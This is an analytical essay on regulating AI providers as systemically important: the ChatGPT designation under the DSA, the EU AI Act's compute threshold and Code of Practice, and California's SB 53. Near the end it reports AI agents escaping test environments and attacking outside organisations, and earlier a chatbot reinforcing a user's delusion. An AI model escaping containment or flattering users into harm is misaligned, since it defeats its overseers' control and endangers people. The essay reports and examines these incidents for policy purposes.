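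The evidence on critical functions is mixed. In the British survey, 80% of the firms that answered the questions about agents had deployed some, mostly to support human decisions. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any sensitive activity such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. If Claude stopped working for a day, most of these firms would probably work more slowly but keep serving customers. A model that screens payments for fraud would meet the criterion more easily, because a bank might have to hold payments until screening resumed.

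The effects of an outage are also a poor measure of how much a bank depends on some AI tools. If a bank's engineers use Claude to write code for its payment system, the code keeps running when Claude is down. But a security flaw that Claude introduced would remain in the code, and other banks might have the same flaw. The register might list Claude as a minor productivity tool even though the bank's payments depended on the quality of the code it wrote.

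Substitutability also depends on how a bank uses the model. A bank can give its staff a different chatbot within days, and several companies sell models of similar ability. Replacing the model in a system that assesses loan applications takes much longer, because the bank has to repeat its tests and may have to rewrite the model's instructions. Preparing a backup in advance would shorten the delay, but it would not have helped much on the morning in September 2026 when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed.

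On this evidence, the largest model providers probably meet the first criterion, and meet the other two only for some uses. This fits the officials' view that designation is likely in future but not imminent. This assessment could change quickly if banks let AI agents make payments or approve loans, even if the banks spent no more on AI.

Designation would address some of these problems better than others. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this advisory group noted in February that financial firms have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often arrive at short notice. Members saw this as a possible source of correlated risk. A single bank would struggle to get better terms by itself, but an overseer could recommend that a provider give longer notice and keep the old version available while banks test the new one.

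An overseer would find it harder to judge whether Claude's answers were right than whether it was available, secure and properly documented. Claude could pass those checks and still reject the wrong loan applicants at every bank that used it. To find such an error, inspectors would also need the banks' lending records.

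## ChatGPT and the EU rules for very large platforms

Financial authorities have not yet designated a company that specialises in AI, but on 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated OpenAI's main product, ChatGPT, as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The designation was based on the size of ChatGPT's public audience, not on how many banks or hospitals rely on OpenAI. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA. The 27 other designated services include Google Search and Facebook.

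### Who qualifies and what they must do

The Digital Services Act applies to intermediary services, which carry or store information that other people supply. All of them have some basic duties, and platforms and search engines take on more if the European Commission designates them. To be designated, a service must average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. User numbers are a reasonable guide to how far a false answer or a dangerous product can spread, but a poor guide to dependence, since most people who lose ChatGPT for an afternoon can use something else.

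Companies report their own user numbers. The Commission publishes them without endorsing the method behind them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A service near the threshold therefore has a reason to count conservatively. The gaming platform Roblox, designated on the same day as ChatGPT, declared 46.6 million users. Google has gone to court over the designation of its Shopping service, partly to clarify how companies should count users, according to MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026). A service can leave the list if its audience shrinks, as the adult site Stripchat did in 2025.

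Article 34 of the DSA requires providers of designated services to look for four groups of systemic risk. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT poses serious risks in all four, though it works differently from older services. A social network can show one post to millions of people, while ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user.

| Group of risks in Article 34 | Possible example on an older service | Possible example in ChatGPT |
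|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | A marketplace recommends an unsafe toy | A user tricks the model into explaining how to commit a fraud |
| Fundamental rights, including media pluralism | A ranking system buries small newspapers | Readers take the model's summary and never visit the newspaper |
| Civic debate, elections and public security | Fake accounts spread the wrong polling date | The model gives thousands of voters the wrong date |
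| Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | A video feed keeps a child awake all night | The model encourages a user's delusion |

The provider must assess these risks every year, and again before it launches a function likely to have a critical effect on them. It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. Independent auditors check the assessment and the measures every year, and vetted researchers can request data from the provider, as Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* explains. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

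The provider chooses and pays its auditor, much as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. The DSA removes one of Andersen's conflicts of interest by excluding auditors that have recently sold the provider other services connected with the audit, and it forbids fees that depend on the audit's result.

Article 34 of the DSA also counts harm that comes from how people behave on a service, so a provider must treat fake accounts and automated abuse as part of its service's systemic risk. Most financial regimes do not count this kind of harm. A bank's systemic score does not rise because its borrowers commit fraud. Under DORA, the overseer of Amazon's cloud examines whether the service is resilient and has little reason to ask what criminals do with it. The DSA's approach suits AI models better than the financial one, because a model can help a fraudster while working exactly as its developer intended.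 It resembles gatekeeper liability but does not require proof of a particular loss.

### Is a chatbot a search engine?

On 22 October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). The Commission aimed to finish its review in the first quarter of 2026 (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*), but took five months longer. By then OpenAI had reported a higher average of about 159.1 million for the six months to 31 March 2026 (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). This is more than Bing's 119 million users but less than half of Google Search's 364 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with designation (European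 Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

Even the first user figure was far above the threshold, so the delay was over whether a service that writes its own answers can be a search engine at all. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format".

Supporters of designation relied on the second phrase. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the definition doesn't require a list of links, so a written summary of what the chatbot found online also counts. Lorente and Gardhouse added that a recital of the EU AI Act describes almost exactly this case, a chatbot that searches the web and combines several sources into a single output. They also noted that Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries into their own results.

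Joan Barata, a specialist in platform law, objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, he distinguished helping people search from giving them elaborate answers, even answers that began with a search. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* raises the related problem that the law assumes an intermediary is broadly neutral towards other people's material, whereas a chatbot composes most of what it shows.

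The Commission's reading is convincing when ChatGPT consults the web. The user then receives information from current websites, often with links, and it would be odd if the DSA covered Google's summaries but not ChatGPT's. The reading is less convincing when the model answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the trained model then serves as a search engine's index, because it stores knowledge and retrieves it on request. But they accept that this knowledge can no longer be traced to particular sources, and a model without web access can't search any website, let alone, in principle, all of them.

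The distinction also affects who counts as a user. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, because the system itself determines when to search. This made no difference for ChatGPT, whose search users alone were more than three times the threshold. But it would matter for a hypothetical rival with 60 million users in the EU, of whom 40 million receive answers from the web in a typical month. That assistant would qualify if the Commission counted everyone, but not if it counted only search users.

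Lorente and Gardhouse propose treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform. Paying customers can create "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents, and publish them for any registered user to find. These resemble videos or posts on a social network. But OpenAI has not said how many people use them, so the European Commission would have struggled to show that this part of ChatGPT passes 45 million users. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" in its announcement, but designated it only as a search engine.

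A platform label might also have given OpenAI some protection from liability. EU law generally shields platforms from liability for illegal material that users upload, provided they remove it promptly once they know about it. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were other people's material. The danger seems real but smaller than the article suggests. Lorente and Gardhouse base their case on prompts and custom GPTs, which users do supply, and protection for those would not naturally extend to the model's replies.

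### Search, conversation and everything else

The Commission had not published the full text of its decision by early September 2026, so the first accounts of its scope relied on the press release and interviews. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that ChatGPT's conversations are largely outside the designation. For example, the extra duties should apply when a user asks for the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user then asks whom to vote for.

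Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see room for a broader reading. Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. The Commission also says it can investigate related systems where applicable, but it has focused on one part of a service before. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messaging. PPC Land reports that the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because 51.7 million people use Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public.

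ChatGPT is harder than WhatsApp to divide into parts the rules cover and parts they don't. A WhatsApp user can tell a public channel from a private message, but in ChatGPT the same model answers both questions about the election in the same window, and the second answer may draw on what the model found for the first. A serious risk assessment could hardly cover one answer and ignore the other. The broad reading is therefore strongest when a conversation includes search, and weakest when someone confides in ChatGPT for months and the model never consults a website. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so the narrow reading could exclude about half of what people ask it.

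Some of the worst reported harms come from that half, or could easily come from it. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation into a man whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced. The chatbot encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and take more ketamine. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the DSA, told reporters that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She named emotional dependency and manipulative design among the risks that the strongest duties may not cover. The AI Act's separate rules for the most capable models concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, so they may do little about these risks.

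Szczepanski (2026), in *ChatGPT under the DSA*, has the opposite worry, that a law about the public circulation of other people's content could be used to supervise private conversations. This would be a serious objection if the Commission needed to read those conversations, but an advisory board of national regulators considers systemic risks to be about a service's design and large-scale effects, not individual pieces of content, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. OpenAI could, for example, test how ChatGPT responds to a thousand simulated users in distress without opening anyone's chat.

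Privacy makes outside research on ChatGPT harder. The DSA gives many researchers a right to a service's publicly accessible data. This is valuable on a social network but covers little of ChatGPT, where most material is private. Vetted researchers can ask for more. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect similar studies of ChatGPT. The route has been difficult so far. PPC Land reports that applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator received by the end of 2025.

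The rules apply more clearly to advertising than to some other parts of ChatGPT. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, and OpenAI will have to include the advertising system in its risk assessment and keep a public archive of the advertisements.

How the rules apply to AI agents is much less clear. If a user asks ChatGPT to find and book a cheap flight, only the finding is a search. A mistaken booking could still fit one of the four groups of risk, because Article 34 counts consumer protection among fundamental rights. The duty to assess important new functions before launch would be useful for agents, since it applies before anyone has lost money. But the law firm Slaughter and May warns that generative AI changes quickly through model updates and new features, and that companies have little guidance on how to assess it. OpenAI will have to decide whether a new model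 that handles the same tasks more independently counts as a new function.

People also use OpenAI's models through other companies' products. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot gives the same wrong advice about a painkiller as ChatGPT's search answers. OpenAI has to assess the risk to ChatGPT's users. The pharmacy's customers appear not to count as ChatGPT users, and the pharmacy is too small to be designated itself, so nobody has to assess the risk to them under these rules. They would benefit if OpenAI corrected the model, but not if it only added a filter to ChatGPT. A provider that sold only to businesses could supply the model for hundreds of such chatbots without having a service that could be designated.

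In October 2025 the Commission said that AI models could fall under the DSA if companies built them into services it had already designated. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and into X's recommender systems. Grok needed no designation of its own because X was already designated. An equally capable assistant with its own website would stay outside the DSA's top tier until it had 45 million users and the Commission had decided how to classify it.

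### What the duties have achieved so far

The Commission designated its first 19 services in April 2023 and issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025. According to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), that decision concerned matters such as advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, and did not enforce the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

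The European Commission issued the first fine for breaching those duties on 28 May 2026, fining the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. It had also failed to examine properly how its recommendations and its deals with influencers could spread those goods. An independent testing organisation bought products from the site for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests.

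On 20 July the Commission fined another Chinese marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million. It faulted both AliExpress's assessment of the risks and its measures to reduce them (European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026)). According to Jahangir, AliExpress had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products. The company called the decision disproportionate and said that the Commission had ignored its improvements.

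A general essay on the dangers of chatbots would probably not satisfy the Commission, which will expect evidence about ChatGPT itself. Testers could check OpenAI's claims by asking ChatGPT thousands of questions, much as they checked Temu's by ordering chargers. But the Commission has won its first cases on systemic risk where harm was easiest to demonstrate. Harm from ChatGPT would be harder to demonstrate because there is no agreed standard for how a chatbot should answer a lonely teenager, as there is for the safety of a charger.

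Cases about design are closer to the problems of ChatGPT. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll could harm its users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Later that month it opened proceedings against the retailer Shein, partly over systems that reward shoppers with points (Isola, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, 2026). In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. If these cases succeed, it could use the same reasoning against a chatbot that flatters people into talking for longer, provided the chatbot's designation covers conversations.

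The companies' own assessments have often been weak. The board of national regulators reported in July 2026 that outsiders consistently identified risks that platforms' self-assessments had missed. On 3 December the Commission announced a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements, many of them posted by automated fake accounts. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest this. Independent auditors were supposed to check its work every year, so if the Commission is right, they either missed the problem or failed to get Meta to solve it.

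Companies' promises to the regulator have not been reliable either. In June 2025, AliExpress made binding commitments on matters such as its recommender systems and tracing sellers, but the Commission later found that they lacked measurable targets and outside verification. After a fine, a company must submit a plan to fix the problem, and the board of national regulators gives an opinion on it. The board considered parts of X's plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted it after X provided clarifications.

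Enforcement is slow compared with AI development. Temu's fine came two years after its designation and closed only one of four lines of investigation (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*). At that pace, a fine for a poor first assessment of ChatGPT would come in late 2028 or 2029, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced the models assessed. The yearly assessments and the right to demand information matter more because the Commission can use them while a model is still in service.

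The Commission is also a political body, which is unusual for a supervisor. Verfassungsblog points out that the Commission can adjust the pace of a case or the size of a fine to suit wider diplomacy, and that the United States has threatened trade measures over its enforcement of digital law. Bank supervisors usually have more protection from such pressure. Both systemic-risk fines so far were against Chinese marketplaces. That may only be because products such as chargers are easy to test, but a decision against OpenAI, a US company, would test the Commission's independence more.

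## The EU AI Act's models with systemic risk

The pharmacy's chatbot falls outside the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), but the EU's AI Act may apply to the model behind it. The AI Act places duties on the providers of the most capable AI models, whichever products other companies build on them. A model used in hundreds of small chatbots can therefore be covered even if none of the chatbots is large enough for the DSA's strictest rules.

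The Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into other firms' products. Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have further duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which providers fall into each tier. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

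### Two ways into the class

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the supply chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

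A model can enter the class by exceeding 10^25 FLOP of training compute, at which point the Act presumes it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its test results, how autonomously it can act and how many people use it. The Act comes closest to measuring dependence in Annex XIII's presumption that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

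| | Presumption | Designation under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying the Commission | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel |
| When the duties start | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
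| How to contest it | Arguments submitted with the notification | A request for reassessment after at least six months |

The Commission has had the power to designate models since 2 August 2025, but it does not appear to have announced any designations by early December 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes information from providers and technical discussions with them, but no designations, so the class seems to consist of models that entered through the presumption. The American council needed a long review and a vote to designate MetLife, while an AI provider in the EU mostly has to calculate its model's training compute and report the result.

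### Estimating training compute

For many large language models, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Roughly two of the six produce a prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore uses:

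6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just inside the class. With 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the model would be just outside.

Providers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass the threshold in about 23 days.

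The provider must count compute beyond the main training run. If it generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, it must include the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which it distils a smaller one. If a rival copied some of Claude's abilities by querying it on a large scale, the rival would not have to count the compute Anthropic used to train Claude. The rival's model might be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

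The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. A model estimated to have used 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations could therefore have used as few as 0.84 × 10^25, which is below the 10^25 threshold. This uncertainty is tolerable when the provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but would be harder to defend if exceeding the threshold were conclusive.

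### Notification, rebuttal and reassessment

A provider must estimate the compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it has been trained, which is more warning than financial regulators usually get.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model is an exception. It would normally have to show, with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Similarly, good management does not lower a global bank's score. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify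 the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially.

If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The guidelines describe no equivalent for a model that entered through the presumption. Hacker and colleagues worry that models will drop out of the class as newer ones overtake them, but in practice the moving standard may help new models more than older ones. A provider that trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP today has a reasonable case for exemption, while the provider of an equally capable model that was among the best at its launch has no obvious occasion to make the same case.

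The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, including later versions that behave differently. An updated version therefore does not require a new notification, but the provider must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use.

### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Integrators and deployers often train a model further on their own data. Under the guidelines, a firm that does this becomes the provider of the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

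For the model with 200 billion parameters, a third of the original training compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on about 3.3 trillion more tokens. A bank that trained it on 10 billion tokens of its own documents would use 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the original compute, so it would remain a customer. If a firm cannot find out or estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A firm that exceeds the limit takes on the duties for models with systemic risk.

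The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large at present. The rule protects small firms, but compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, since brief training can remove many of a model's safeguards. But the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still try to hold a firm responsible for a small but dangerous change.

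A developer outside Europe can also clearly forbid the use of its model in the Union. If an integrator puts the model into a product for the European market anyway, the integrator becomes the provider and would have to assess a model it did not train, perhaps without the developer's help.

The Act exempts providers of free open-source models from some paperwork unless the models have systemic risk. The developer of a highly capable open-weight model must therefore assess it before release.

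### What the provider must do

Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level. It must also track serious incidents, report them to the authorities, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. None of these duties requires the provider to keep the service running, even for critical users such as hospitals.

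The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. A provider that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risk. It identifies each model's risks, analyses them using tests and other evidence, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the provider must add safeguards or withhold the model. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

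The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. Other providers must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories enjoy a presumption of conformity, but the Commission's guidelines reserve that presumption for companies that follow formal technical standards. A signatory could therefore, in principle, follow the Code and still breach the Act.

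According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires the provider to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership (managing the risk), support and monitoring for those who manage it, and assurance (checking that the whole arrangement works). The provider must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Banks divide responsibility similarly, because a manager under pressure to launch a product should not be the only judge of whether it is safe.

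Providers still have a great deal of discretion. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task if willing. This risks overstating the model's abilities, which is the safer mistake in such a test. Another company could count refusals as failures, which would make an equally capable model look less dangerous. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements, so that the AI Office could compare them.

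The Code lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies a provider should consider. Its examples of safeguards include ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying the model behind each agent. The European Commission confirms in an FAQ that the duties cover a model's use in agents, and that a model's autonomy or access to tools can count towards designation.

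These provisions help, but each provider applies them only to its own model. Anthropic could test whether several copies of Claude collude in a simulated market, but it could not easily test the purchasing agents in the earlier example, which belong to rival manufacturers and may run on different companies' models with private instructions. No provider is responsible for assessing the whole market.

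### Is the threshold still sensible?

The threshold reflects the technology of 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

As more models pass the threshold, the regulator has to spend time on many that are no longer near the frontier. A fixed threshold also misses models that reach a dangerous ability with less compute as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model with that ability that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train this year would take 10^25 next year and 3.3 × 10^24 the year after. It would then be below the threshold, and its provider would no longer have to notify the regulator.

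Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers the cost of using a model, not of training one, so it does not show how quickly the threshold is becoming outdated. But it suggests that abilities that only a few companies can afford to offer now will soon be widely available.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore solve only one of these problems. It would fit the Act's definition, which concerns the most advanced models, and leave the AI Office fewer models to supervise, but it would exempt more of the efficient models. If the concern is whether a model can help someone build a weapon, its capabilities matter much more than its rank among other models.

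The main argument for using compute is that a provider can estimate it before training starts, while benchmark results come later and depend on the choice of test. The Commission can also change the threshold or add other measures without a new law. The threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can rebut, and the Commission can also designate models below it. These points make a convincing case for using compute as a first filter, but a less convincing one for keeping the threshold unchanged, especially while the Commission seems not to have used its power to designate models below it.

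Compute also doesn't measure how many companies depend on a model. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider this number, but the definition of systemic risk may limit its ability to do so.

### The legal critique

Hacker and colleagues object mainly to the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If this means that older models cannot pose the same kind of risk at all, almost no risk qualifies, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. They conclude that a more moderate reading is correct, under which a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly worse.

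This reading produces odd results for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Newer models generally hallucinate less, so the risk may not count as systemic under the Act, even if a single error reaches the customers of a thousand companies. Hacker and colleagues see a possible but narrow argument for counting it anyway, because people may be more likely to believe a fluent model when it is wrong.

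They are more confident that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, although they describe the evidence on whether advanced models are more biased as mixed. They argue partly that companies use the best models in more places, so a bias does more damage. This argument depends more on a model's reach than on its capabilities, and it would apply almost as well to hallucinations. It also suggests that the Act would be clearer if reach alone were enough for a risk to qualify.

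The requirement of a significant impact on the "Union market" is also a problem. Read narrowly, it would exclude a serious harm to democracy that had little economic effect. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading that treats fundamental rights as part of the legal order on which the market depends, but they would rather delete the requirement. They also want the law to separate the definition of systemic risk from the question of which providers have extra duties.

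The authors also criticise the Code for leaving fundamental rights off its list of four named risks. Providers must consider these rights when they look for other risks, but they have more freedom to conclude that no action is needed. The Commission seems to take a broader view. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks.

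The AI Act also overlaps with the Digital Services Act (DSA). A provider may build its model into a service designated under the DSA, as OpenAI has with ChatGPT. In that case, a recital of the AI Act presumes that complying with the DSA's risk rules also satisfies the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant other risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption can work only if the assessment covers the model and the service together. Otherwise, a risk arising from their combination could escape both laws.

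### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

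The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if discussion fails. This is sensible when the regulator has much to learn, but the Office is also short of staff. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, which would be less than one person per model if the class contained 40 models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

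Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not ask every provider, because it was already in close contact with some.

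The most important case so far concerns incidents during internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

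On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so neither company was under formal investigation yet.

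Both companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This argument is strongest for a new model that nobody outside the company has used, and weaker for a new version of a model already on sale, because the European Commission regards the two versions as the same model. The Commission also says that providers must manage a model's risks throughout its life, which begins with its main training run. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

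Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Commission has the better argument about the Act's purpose, because a provider must notify it of a powerful model before training ends, which would make little sense if every risk began at launch. The companies have a serious argument about the wording, because a model excluded from the definition is not a general-purpose model at all. If they win, a laboratory could cause systemic harm with its most capable model while owing duties only for the weaker ones it sells.

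The AI Office is also considering closer supervision inside companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, independent experts with employee-like access to a provider's models and staff. They could observe tests before a model is on the market. The workshop will discuss who is qualified, how much they may see, and when a provider may remove material from their reports.

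The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a company that builds on a model complain if it believes the model's provider has broken the rules. Such a company may notice a fault that the provider's own tests missed, though it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace. The AI Office promises to keep complaints confidential, but this protects the company only if the provider cannot guess who complained.

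The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, leaves these powers over general-purpose models largely unchanged. But according to the European Commission, it postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for uses such as assessing job applicants or borrowers, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. So if a lender uses Claude to assess loan applications, Anthropic's duties for the model apply now, but the high-risk duties for the lending system do not yet apply.

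## Model, company or deployed system: California, New York and rival proposals

The EU AI Act attaches its duties to particular models. California and New York also start with a model, but mainly to identify a company, whose duties then extend to its security and to AI it never releases. Other proposals would base regulation on the company alone. There is also a case for regulating the finished product, since an agent that can spend money is more dangerous than a chatbot running on the same model.

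### California's two tests

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. A model with a trillion parameters would reach this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both tests apply automatically, without a vote like the one that designated MetLife.

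*California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, places most of its duties on large developers. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer sets its own risk thresholds but must follow its published framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 therefore clearly covers unreleased models, while lawyers still disagree about whether the EU AI Act does.

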